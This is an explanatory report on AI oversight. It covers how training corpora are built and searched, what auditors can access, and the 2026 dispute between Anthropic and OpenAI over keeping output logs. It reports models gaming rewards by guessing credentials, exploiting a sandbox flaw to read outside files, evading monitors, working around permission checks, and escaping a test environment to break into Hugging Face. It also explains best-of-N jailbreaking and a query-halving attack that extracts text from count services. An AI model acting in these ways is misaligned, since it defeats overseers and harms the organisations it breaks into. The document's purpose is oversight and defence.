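# Searchable training data and retained output logs in the oversight of AI

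## What developers hold: training data and records of output

The developer of a large language model holds two very large records. One is the training corpus, which is all the text and other data that the model learned from, in the form the developer used. The other is a record of what people and programs have since asked the model and what it produced in reply. Both are mostly private. Current debates about AI oversight include whether developers should be able or required to search these records, and whether they should keep them and open them to anyone else.

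A model that scores very well on a mathematics exam may have been trained on the questions or answers, which researchers call contamination. Its score may then reflect memory more than mathematical ability. To find out whether this happened, someone has to search the training data. When a tester catches a model reading files it had no permission to open, someone has to search records of earlier runs, if those still exist, to find out whether it has done this before.

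### Making a corpus

Language models process and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a modern training corpus contains trillions of them. Most come from web crawls, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, gives away the copies it collects, and the larger developers also run their own crawlers. Much of a raw crawl is spam, menus and duplicate pages, so the work after crawling is mostly removing unwanted text.

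Leading developers don't publish how they assemble their training data. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, releases the training data for its Olmo models, so its steps can be traced. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that try to detect whether a given text was in a model's training data, describes how Ai2 assembled the corpus for OLMo 2. The web pages came from a raw collection called DCLM-Pool. Its compilers removed poor pages with rule-of-thumb filters, removed duplicates, used a small program to score the remaining pages for quality, and kept the top 10%. Ai2 then mixed these pages with academic papers, mathematical web pages, proofs, encyclopedia articles and computer code. The smaller models were trained on 4 trillion tokens, which is one full pass through this mix. The largest was trained on 6 trillion, so about half of the material was used twice.

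*Olmo 3* (2025), on the next generation of these models, describes a "midtraining" stage after the main run, in which the model trains on another 100 billion tokens of better material. Ai2 drew these unevenly from a larger pool. It used all 5.62 billion tokens of one set of synthetic mathematics (text that another model wrote), but only 1.73 of the 3.88 billion tokens in a second such set and 10 of the 21.4 billion in a set of code. It also ran a decontamination step to remove test material from the mix.

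Searching the raw source is different from searching the data a model was trained on, and the two are easily confused. Finding an exam question in Common Crawl shows only that the question was on the web at the time of the crawl. The developer may have since removed the page through filtering, deduplication, or the quality cut that removed nine pages in ten. A hit in Ai2's midtraining pool would be much better evidence, but for that set of code it would still mean only about an even chance that the model trained on the document. A search of web data can also miss a question that the model did train on, because old crawls don't contain synthetic text or material that a developer licensed or commissioned. Only the final corpus can settle whether the model trained on the question, and a plain text search of that corpus can settle it only for the wording searched.

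The developer then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of examples of the desired behavior, and after that trains it with reinforcement learning (RL). An RL environment is a task setting, such as a simulated computer with a job to finish, in which the developer rewards the model for success. The model produces its own training material as it attempts the tasks, so the developer would need to search the tasks, the reward rules and the record of every attempt, as well as text from elsewhere.

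Training environments can have faults that a search of web pages would not reveal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, gives an example. (A system card is the document on testing and risks that a developer publishes with a new model.) Some of the environments in which the model learned to operate a computer inadvertently rewarded it for guessing passwords and other credentials. Related cheating then showed up in environments that Anthropic had held out of training. The company audited every computer-use environment in the training mix and removed the faulty ones from later runs.

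### Prompts, transcripts, logs and flags

A prompt is everything given to the model, including instructions a company has added that the user never sees. The output is what the model returns. A model working as an agent also calls tools to run commands, open web pages and edit files, sometimes over hundreds of steps. The transcript is the full record of one such run, including the instructions, outputs, tool calls, tool results and any recorded reasoning (the "chain of thought" that many models write before they answer).

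An output log is a stored record of prompts and outputs, with details such as the time, the account and the model version. It may hold complete transcripts or much less. Its retention period is how long the provider keeps it before deleting it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers had to accept 30 days of retention to use Fable 5 when it came out in June 2026. Some business customers want zero data retention (ZDR) instead, a provider's promise not to store their prompts and outputs after processing a request. Customer-held logs are a middle option. The customer controls the storage, but the provider's automated systems may check the logs.

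A safety flag is a mark that an automated monitor puts on a run that looks suspicious. Flags take almost no space and are easy to count, so developers tend to publish the counts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

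That number is hard to interpret by itself. Astra may well have misbehaved half as often, or it may have been harder to catch, which would also reduce the number of flags. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating material in its chain of thought, and that it could sometimes get past the internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. To tell these explanations apart, someone has to read transcripts, including some that no monitor flagged.

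Labels have the same problem. The card includes results on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how its work will be graded or monitored as well as about the task, and "oversight gaming", in which it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test. Six days after publication, OpenAI rewrote the section, removed a chart to reduce confusion, and added excerpts from chains of thought, apparently because readers needed to see what the flagged cases looked like. If OpenAI had kept only the flags, it could not have re-sorted old cases under a clearer definition.

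Anthropic also reports such a rate, saying that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions the company monitored inside its own offices. It adds that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. The company could calculate the rate from flags, but it could not judge from them what the model was trying to do.

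### Keeping, searching, tracing and opening

Keeping a record, searching it, tracing an output to a cause in it, and letting outsiders search it are four different powers, and a developer can have some without the others. People conflate them when they argue about these records.

Developers have to keep records before anyone can search them. Answering the exam question requires saving the corpus as the model trained on it, stage by stage. A list of web addresses is not enough, because pages change and the list leaves out what the filters removed. Answering the question about past behavior requires saving transcripts long enough that they still exist when someone thinks to ask. Anthropic's card describes a case in which the question came late. An outside partner caught Fable 5.1 using a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment for a test, to read files outside it. The partner's investigation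 showed that the previous model, Fable 5, had used the same exploit. A tester can learn this only from saved runs of the old model or by running it again. The company notes that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught this and other recent cases.

A developer may keep all its training data and output logs and still be unable to find what it needs in them. Search tools for large corpora rely on an index, a data structure built once so that later searches need not read the whole corpus. With an index, a developer can check whether an exam was in the training data by searching for a sentence from it. Logs are harder to search because the searcher is usually looking for a kind of conduct rather than a string of words, and a model can commit the same violation with quite different commands. Anthropic had experts read hundreds of transcripts for its alignment assessment and used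 models to review many more.

Tracing an output to its cause is harder still, because a match in the training data doesn't prove that the data caused the output. If the exam is in the corpus, the model could have memorized it, but it might have solved the problems anyway. Estimating which training examples caused a model's behavior, and by how much, is a separate task called data attribution. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, presents OLMoTrace, a system that takes a model's output and shows long word-for-word matches in its full training data within moments. The matches are very useful, but despite the system's name, the user still has to work out whether they explain the output. Similarly, a log can show that a model has guessed passwords before without showing why. Anthropic could give a reason because it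 could check what its training environments had rewarded.

A developer that searches its own training corpus and reports that an exam was not in it may be right, but nobody else can check without access to the data. The developer could put a search tool on the web, as Ai2 has done for its own data. It could also grant confidential access, which lets an auditor, a court or a regulator examine the data under terms that forbid publishing it. Public search is hardly an option for output logs, because they are full of other people's conversations. An outsider who wants to know whether a model has done something before will therefore need confidential access or have to take the developer's word.

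### From open corpora to a single sentence

Outsiders could often search the early open corpora. Ai2 keeps a list of the tools. One offers full-text search of C4, Google's cleaned-up version of Common Crawl. Another covers C4, the Pile (a mixed collection from the volunteer group EleutherAI), ROOTS (a multilingual corpus from the BigScience project) and the captions in LAION, an image dataset. A third searches ROOTS one language at a time, and a fourth counts and compares the contents of C4, the Pile and RedPajama, a later corpus. Ai2 recommends these tools because it considers data hard to understand or document without some hands-on exploration.

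Later tools search more text. The thesis *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* describes one that covers four open corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens, and a more compact one that covers 83 terabytes of text, including the Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025. Searches with the compact tool found that many important benchmarks were heavily contaminated. But a match in a Common Crawl snapshot shows only that the text was in the raw source. That is good grounds for suspicion about any model whose developer used that crawl, but it does not show what any particular closed model trained on.

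The developers of the strongest models, by contrast, disclose less, and their descriptions of training data have become shorter even within the past year or so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, listed public web data up to February 2025, non-public data from third parties, work by data-labeling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data that the company generated itself. The card for Fable 5.1, from September 2026, is about 200 pages long, but its description of sources mentions only public information from the internet, "public and private datasets", and synthetic data from other models, followed by a few lines on filtering and on how the company's crawler behaves. It no longer lists user data. Anthropic may have used none this time, or it may now count user data as a private dataset. The newsletter item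 *Behold Mythos!* listed the training data and methods of the previous model, Fable 5, as "undisclosed". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found nothing meaningfully new in the section on training for the model after Fable 5.1.

OpenAI's system cards give less detail about training data. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* for GPT-5.2 still named three broad kinds of source: the public internet, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. The GPT-6 Astra card has one sentence about training data, which mentions "diverse datasets" and a processing pipeline that, among other things, reduces personal information.

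OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a seven-page form that European law now requires, gives more detail. OpenAI ticked the largest size category for text (more than 10 trillion tokens), images, audio and video. It disclosed that it had made synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, that experienced professionals had written examples of office work, and that it may train on conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. It dated the crawled material from about March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI did not exist in 2013, so some of this material presumably came from other people's crawls. The only public dataset it named was Common Crawl. In the field for the most relevant domain names, it entered only categories, such as "legal and government resources". An examiner who wants to know whether GPT-6 Astra trained on her questions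 can learn from the form that the corpus includes web crawls and may include users' chats, either of which could contain her questions.

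## Who should be able to search training data: three positions

The examiner who wants to know whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on her questions could get a better answer in three ways. OpenAI could let everyone search the corpus. It could let an auditor search it under a duty of secrecy and report the finding to her. Or it could run the search itself and tell her the result. Support for these options overlaps a little. For example, EleutherAI published the Pile for anyone to download, and has also helped demonstrate a way to search data while keeping it hidden.

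### Public search

The makers of fully open models, including Ai2, EleutherAI and the Swiss project behind the multilingual Apertus models, favor public search and practice it. Their simplest argument is that a developer's statement about its training data is worth little if nobody else can check it.

Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) add a safety argument in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*. Developers mostly control harmful output with filters and by training models to refuse, but users find prompts that get around both. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can also train the refusals away, leaving whatever the model learned from its corpus. They conclude that analyzing and curating the training data is "the only reliable approach to LLM security and safety". They also think samples are too weak for this, because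 earlier audits of 1% of Common Crawl or a million random pages are fine for exploring but can't support a guarantee.

Researchers built a full-text index of 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus and searched it for 17 substances named in a book on making chemical weapons. About 3 million English documents mentioned at least one. Most hits were for common substances such as glycerine and nitric acid, in contexts unrelated to weapons. But some rare terms used almost only in weapons synthesis appeared in substantial numbers in languages other than English, so a developer that filtered only English text would have missed them.

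The finding is useful, but "only reliable" seems too strong. The team didn't test whether removing those documents would make Apertus safer. If anything, their results on offensive language suggest it might not. Obscene words appeared in hundreds of millions of documents, and Apertus still did well on tests of toxic output.

The other argument for public search is that researchers need the data. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers can use models with published training data to study how models learn, what they memorize and how to audit a corpus.

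One objection to publishing training data is that most developers can't, because the text belongs to other people. Copyright complaints have already forced the Pile offline. Kandpal and colleagues concede much of this, saying that unlicensed data "heavily limits" what developers can share. To avoid the problem, they built the Common Pile, which holds 8 terabytes of public domain or openly licensed text from 30 sources, including patents, court decisions, old books and computer code. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size on similar computing budgets.

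Those Llama models date from 2023, and the larger of the two training runs used 2 trillion tokens. OpenAI reports using more than 10 trillion tokens of text alone for GPT-6 Astra. The Common Pile shows that a developer can make a decent small model from text it can legally share, but nobody has shown this for a model near the frontier.

### Confidential access

Many people who study AI audits would accept less than publication of the training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model itself, including its weights and internal activity. "Outside-the-box" access covers information around the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's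 test results.

They argue against relying on black-box tests partly because a model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and they miss failures they don't think to test for. A developer that knows the test can also adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. And an auditor who sees only outputs can't trace a problem to the data behind it or rule out contamination. In their comparison of methods, even an auditor with white-box access needs outside-the-box access to evaluate the data.

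There is a reasonable case for asking for less than searchable training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs, and that it carries fewer risks than stronger access. Black-box access also lets auditors test what the system does, whereas a corpus contains plenty of text that never affects anyone.

Newer experiments help a little in deciding between these views. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits with different levels of access to a model's internals, numbers of queries and amounts of computing power. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a model treats two groups differently. Deeper access was decisive, however, for detecting a developer that passes off the model's response to one input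 as its response to another. They didn't vary access to training data, so the value of a corpus to an auditor is still disputed. They cite an earlier "auditing game" in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective and a team limited to queries failed. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the game doesn't show how much the data contributed.

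The most specific request for training data comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and behavior. It published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* on July 28, 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The agents wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks that outside investigators need to be able to:

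- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the environments, to reconstruct what happened
- interview staff
- run classifiers over the training data, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training

A classifier here is a language model with a written instruction, such as "mark every case in which an agent leaves its sandbox". It can find conduct that a keyword search would miss, including in the records of reinforcement learning. For the most thorough investigations, METR would add ablations, which remove part of the training data and measure how the resulting model differs. Ablations go well beyond search, but of the items on the list, they could best show whether the data caused the behavior. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

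METR had far less access than this for its own investigation of the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. But the opening of the report, which the blog beSpacific (2026) reposted, lists earlier incidents from training as out of scope. METR could therefore describe what the agents did but could not pursue its own question about which training runs had encouraged it.

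Some evaluators now want to work inside AI companies. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, wants the same access as employees. Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems in October (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). How useful such access is for searching training data depends on how much of the corpus an ordinary employee can read.

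Auditors can also leak the data they are given. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which calls for "deep, secure, and timely access", warns that such access could expose valuable intellectual property, or assets important to national security, to theft or sabotage. METR (2026) disclosed that in March an attacker stole one of its access keys and ran up about $600,000 worth of model use. In May, anyone who found a bug in METR's public transcript viewer could access unpublished evaluation data, including some sensitive model output that METR had stored there by mistake. An outside security researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that attackers had used it. Still, copying a frontier model's training data to an evaluator's servers looks like a bad idea. Casper and colleagues propose ways to avoid it, including secure rooms, controlled remote access and legal penalties.

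Secrecy can hide an auditor's findings as well as the data. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asks people not to say that it "audited" GPT-4 or Claude in its early work. Nondisclosure agreements covered all of that work, and METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. An auditor working under those terms would be of no use to the examiner.

### Leaving search to the developer

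Developers mostly hold this position in practice and have published little argument for it. Much of the case comes from people who want more access and are describing the obstacles. Casper and colleagues quote one public statement, from Google's lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, that there would always be "better methods for verifying the performance of an AI system" than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated. It also concerns performance, and a performance test can't show whether a good score came from memorization.

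Trade secrets are a better argument against public search. Most developers can get much the same web pages, so much of a corpus's value lies in what the developer kept and in what proportions. Ai2, for example, used all of one set of synthetic mathematics and less than half of another, a choice that a rival would otherwise have to find by experiment. Free public search would reveal many such choices, since anyone could count documents by website or subject. The argument is much weaker against answering a single question, because telling an examiner that her exam isn't in the corpus reveals almost nothing about how the developer put the corpus together.

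Copyright gives developers another reason to keep their training data private. Kandpal and colleagues note that lawsuits against developers could bring damages in the billions, and a public search box would let every author look for her own books. That risk hardly justifies refusing a search, because the same reasoning would protect any evidence of wrongdoing, and courts can order an inspection anyway. Contracts with data suppliers are harder to assess. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed using data from partners or other third parties, and a company that sells text has good reason to forbid its customers to display it. The terms are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell how many of these contracts would also forbid an audit. Developers could ask for the right to allow audits when they next negotiate.

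Personal data raises a problem that doesn't depend on the developer's interests. A corpus contains details about people who never agreed to be in it, and researchers have already extracted names, contact details and social security numbers from GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Search would make finding such details much easier. Before training, the Apertus team used markers to replace the email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers it detected. This helps, but no filter of this kind removes every identifying detail, such as a name beside a medical story.

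The case against public search is strongest for hazardous material. The chemical weapons book that Altemir Mariñas and colleagues used was once freely available online and has since disappeared from search indexes, though they think excerpts probably remain in training data. A public index of that data would make any such excerpts easy to find again. Blocking dangerous search terms would stop independent auditors as well as would-be poisoners. On the other hand, outsiders were able to discover child abuse images in LAION-5B, a huge image dataset, because it was public. Hazardous text is also not a good reason to exclude supervised auditors.

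Even inside a company, wide access has risks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) says that internal auditors normally expect unrestricted access to data and records, but that opening proprietary training pipelines to more people could lead to catastrophic misuse. A developer could reasonably argue that only a few trusted employees should search the data.

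But employees can miss things, and nobody outside will know. Anthropic had an AI agent search for evaluation runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three break-ins to other organizations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth break-in in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic was apparently trying to be thorough, but it discovered the gap only because of an outsider's request. Evaluation transcripts are also easier to search exhaustively than a corpus of trillions of tokens.

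### Searching text without seeing it

Many of the developer's objections are to showing the text, but a query service can run an outsider's search on the developer's own machines and return only a count or a summary. EleutherAI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this on a hidden training set of over 200,000 documents. The evaluator received mock data with the same structure as the real data and used it to write and test a search program. EleutherAI, playing the developer, could then review the program, ask for changes, run it on the real data and inspect the results before releasing a summary.

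The evaluator searched for three fairly harmless biological agents that stood in for dangerous ones. The results varied a lot with the search term:

| Search term | Share of returned documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |

EleutherAI could calculate these figures because it knew which documents were relevant. An auditor of a real corpus wouldn't know this, so the count for "influenza" alone wouldn't show her that about four in five hits were irrelevant. Better search methods would help, and so would reading a small sample of the hits, which EleutherAI suggests a developer might allow. The examiner has an easier task because she already has the text of her questions and needs little more than a count.

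A service that returns counts can also reveal text. Goyal and colleagues point out that people can extract training data by querying a model. Those attacks don't target count services, but a simple attack on such a service is possible. Someone who knows the opening words of a private page could ask how often those words are followed by any word from one half of the dictionary, then keep halving the list according to the answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, 17 questions are enough to find the next word, because 2<sup>17</sup> is about 131,000. A 500-word page would take about 8,500 questions, which a program could send in an afternoon.

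The operator of a search service can protect the data by limiting the number of queries, having a person review each one, or withholding counts below, say, ten. Withholding low counts is easy to implement and would protect a page that occurs only once, but it would also hide an exam question that is just as rare.

The examiner also needs to keep her unpublished questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train on them. MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the same problem in model testing, where evaluators who use a developer's ordinary interface hand over their test questions in readable form. In August, OpenMined and its collaborators published a method that aims to keep both the questions and the model secret, and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. A corpus search would need similar protection.

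EleutherAI also notes that its demonstration didn't show how to prove that the search ran on the promised data. A developer could search a cleaned copy instead. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the corpus before training would make it hard to swap the files later, but it wouldn't prove that the model had trained on exactly those files.

### Facts that would settle part of the dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much a company's secrets should weigh against the public's interest in checking its claims. But much of it depends on facts, including how much it costs to make training data searchable. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues used less than 0.1% of the computing power that went into training Apertus. If that holds for larger corpora, developers can't argue that search is too expensive.

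Another question is how much the contents of a corpus reveal about the model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives some evidence that they matter. In its experiments, models trained with added text about AI had to choose between good and bad actions. Extra text about misbehaving AI raised the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51%, while extra text about well-behaved AI lowered it from 45% to 9%. An auditor who searched only for harmful text would have missed the larger effect. If this pattern is common, lists of bad documents will predict behavior poorly, and auditors will need METR's classifiers and ablations more than search tools.

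It also matters how much text a count service leaks at the settings an auditor would need. Someone could measure this by attacking a count service built on an open corpus. How often developers' own searches miss what an outsider would find matters too, but this is the hardest to measure because developers would have to let outsiders repeat searches that the developers believe they did properly.

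## Who should keep output logs, and for how long: the dispute of 2026

A developer can usually keep its training data for as long as it likes. It has less freedom with output logs, because customers write half of what goes into them and some customers have contracts that require the developer to delete everything immediately. For much of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed in public about who should keep these logs and for how long.

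The provider can keep the logs for a fixed time, keep nothing for business customers who qualify, or leave the logs with the customer and have its own software check them there. A fourth position, from data protection law, is that whoever holds the logs should delete them as soon as they have served their purpose.

In the spring of 2026, zero data retention (ZDR) was an ordinary option for businesses. In April, Tangle, a service that routes requests to other companies' models, listed 13 providers with ZDR in its *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)*. They included Anthropic, Google's Vertex platform, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and the French developer Mistral.

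### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic withdrew this option for its strongest models on June 9, 2026, when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* set a 30-day retention period for all prompts and outputs from these models. The rule also covered customers who used the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, though on Amazon's and Google's the data stayed with the cloud provider.

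The rule affected only organizations with ZDR. Anthropic already kept the chats of people on consumer plans and logs for ordinary business customers. Organizations with ZDR could still use older models with nothing kept.

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its simplest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95). A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record could block 297 of the 300 without detecting that they all came from one account.

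Other attacks are slower, and each step looks more innocent. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation Anthropic reported in September that targeted roughly 50 organizations. An AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. OpenAI accepts that attacks can be spread out this way. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

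I think most people would accept this argument, but it supports less than Anthropic's rule.

It shows that some system has to keep information from one request to the next. It doesn't show that the system must keep the full text, that the provider must hold it, or that 30 days is the right period. A best-of-N attack might be over in an hour. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a September post, argues for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" but doesn't explain why that should be 30 days.

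The examples on Anthropic's June page have a weakness too. The company had reported both the state-sponsored spying operation and the data extortion campaign in 2025, so it caught them without the new rule. The rule added only customers with ZDR agreements, who are presumably not the most likely attackers. Anthropic's best answer is that criminals steal business customers' credentials. A thief who uses a bank's account also gets the bank's privacy terms, and the theft would be noticeable only against a record of the account's normal traffic. An AI agent can also misbehave in an honest customer's account.

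In June, Anthropic promised to delete the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it. By October, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* exempted anything that the automated safety systems had flagged, which is a wider exception because some flags are false alarms. Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy* puts the limit for flagged content at two years. Only a small set of approved reviewers can read it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

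### Customers object

Microsoft reacted within a day. According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, Reuters reported on June 10, citing The Verge, that the company was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* explains that Microsoft worried employees would share confidential information with the model. Microsoft has nevertheless offered Fable 5 to its own customers as an optional preview in Microsoft 365 Copilot, with a warning that the model's provider controls how any retained data is stored.

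Other companies were angry as well. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser whose firm works closely with Anthropic, who described an "almost allergic reaction" among businesses. In July, the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir, Satya Nadella and Alex Karp, warned companies that they could lose their know-how by relying on frontier developers. Both men have a commercial interest in this warning, since Microsoft offers its own models and cloud services and Palantir sells software for working with a company's own data. Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't train on business customers' data without permission, but customers can't easily check this.

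Some objections would hold even if every customer trusted Anthropic completely. A bank that lets another company store its data has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Many firms also have strict rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer wouldn't have clearance. These customers told Anthropic that they generally understood why it wanted logs but couldn't use a model on those terms.

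In its August risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. This is decent evidence that the company believed its own argument, because it had a clear commercial reason to keep offering ZDR.

### OpenAI keeps nothing, with exceptions

OpenAI instead promised, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026), to keep offering ZDR to eligible customers of its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. It also previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests. Under ZDR, the text stays in storage that the customer controls, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of any problem the systems find.

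With PSP, OpenAI may keep nothing, but somebody still keeps the text, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He says Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. In his view, ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it.

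Zero data retention (ZDR) is also narrower than its name suggests. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Customers need approval to get ZDR, and even then some features, such as stored conversations and uploaded files, can keep data until the customer deletes it. OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material for human review.

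OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for particular models from particular customers after written notice. It may then keep their content in encrypted logs that staff can't review unless the law requires it. It may also keep flagged content and have people read it when needed to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI can therefore impose something close to Anthropic's rule on one customer at a time. This seems a sensible compromise if OpenAI can tell which customers may pose a risk before it has their logs.

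OpenAI had a clear commercial interest. Forlini writes that the company saw a chance to win customers after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's post mentions unnamed "recent frontier-model deployments" that required customers to accept retention.

### Anthropic moves the logs to the customer

Anthropic changed course on September 1, twelve weeks after the rule took effect, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). EFS lets business customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage while automated systems check them for serious misuse and send alerts to the customer's own staff. Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers, and it consulted a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Work on that scale probably began before OpenAI's post, which was published only 13 days before the announcement.

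Anthropic introduced the new terms alongside Fable 5.1 and a price cut. It was trying to keep its customers, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* noted that observers widely expected the company to file to go public that month. The cloud companies also stand to gain, because although Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, a customer that stores its own logs pays its cloud provider for the storage and for each read and write.

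Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR. This is hard to reconcile with the August risk report, which had called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. Anthropic may have judged that these customers posed little risk, or accepted some risk to keep their business. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that the company's real-time classifiers still apply to these customers and that the company may withdraw the arrangement.

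Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) reached its first customers on November 23, according to Europa Press's *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). By November 25 it was in public beta on Anthropic's platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's still to come. Europa Press reports that customers must keep the logs for 30 days, but The Stack, a technology news site, wrote in September that customers would set their own retention policies.

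By December 2026 the two companies' policies were much closer than in August. Both keep ordinary API logs for about 30 days and offer some business customers automated checks on logs that the customer holds. The main difference is that OpenAI still offers ZDR as a lasting option, while Anthropic treats it as a temporary step towards EFS for its strongest models.

The table compares these terms with others. The retention periods for consumer products, including the one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, come from the companies' 2025 policies and may have changed since.

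| Product | How long the provider keeps prompts and outputs | Exceptions and options |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer plans | 30 days, or five years if the user allows training | Longer for flagged content |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, business | At least 30 days | Temporary ZDR or EFS for eligible customers; longer for flagged content |
| Older Claude models, business | Depends on the customer's agreement | ZDR for eligible customers |
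| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | No ZDR |
| OpenAI API, business | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring | ZDR with approval; some features store data for longer |
| Google Gemini app, consumer | 18 months by default | User can change the period; up to three years for chats that people have reviewed |
| Google Vertex, business | Nothing under ZDR | Tangle listed ZDR as available in April 2026 |
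| DeepSeek app, consumer | No fixed period | Policy allows retention for as long as the service needs the data |

### Deleting data once it has served its purpose

Consumers get the weakest protection in this table. The dispute was about companies with lawyers and large budgets, and neither PSP nor EFS changes anything for a consumer who tells a chatbot about an illness.

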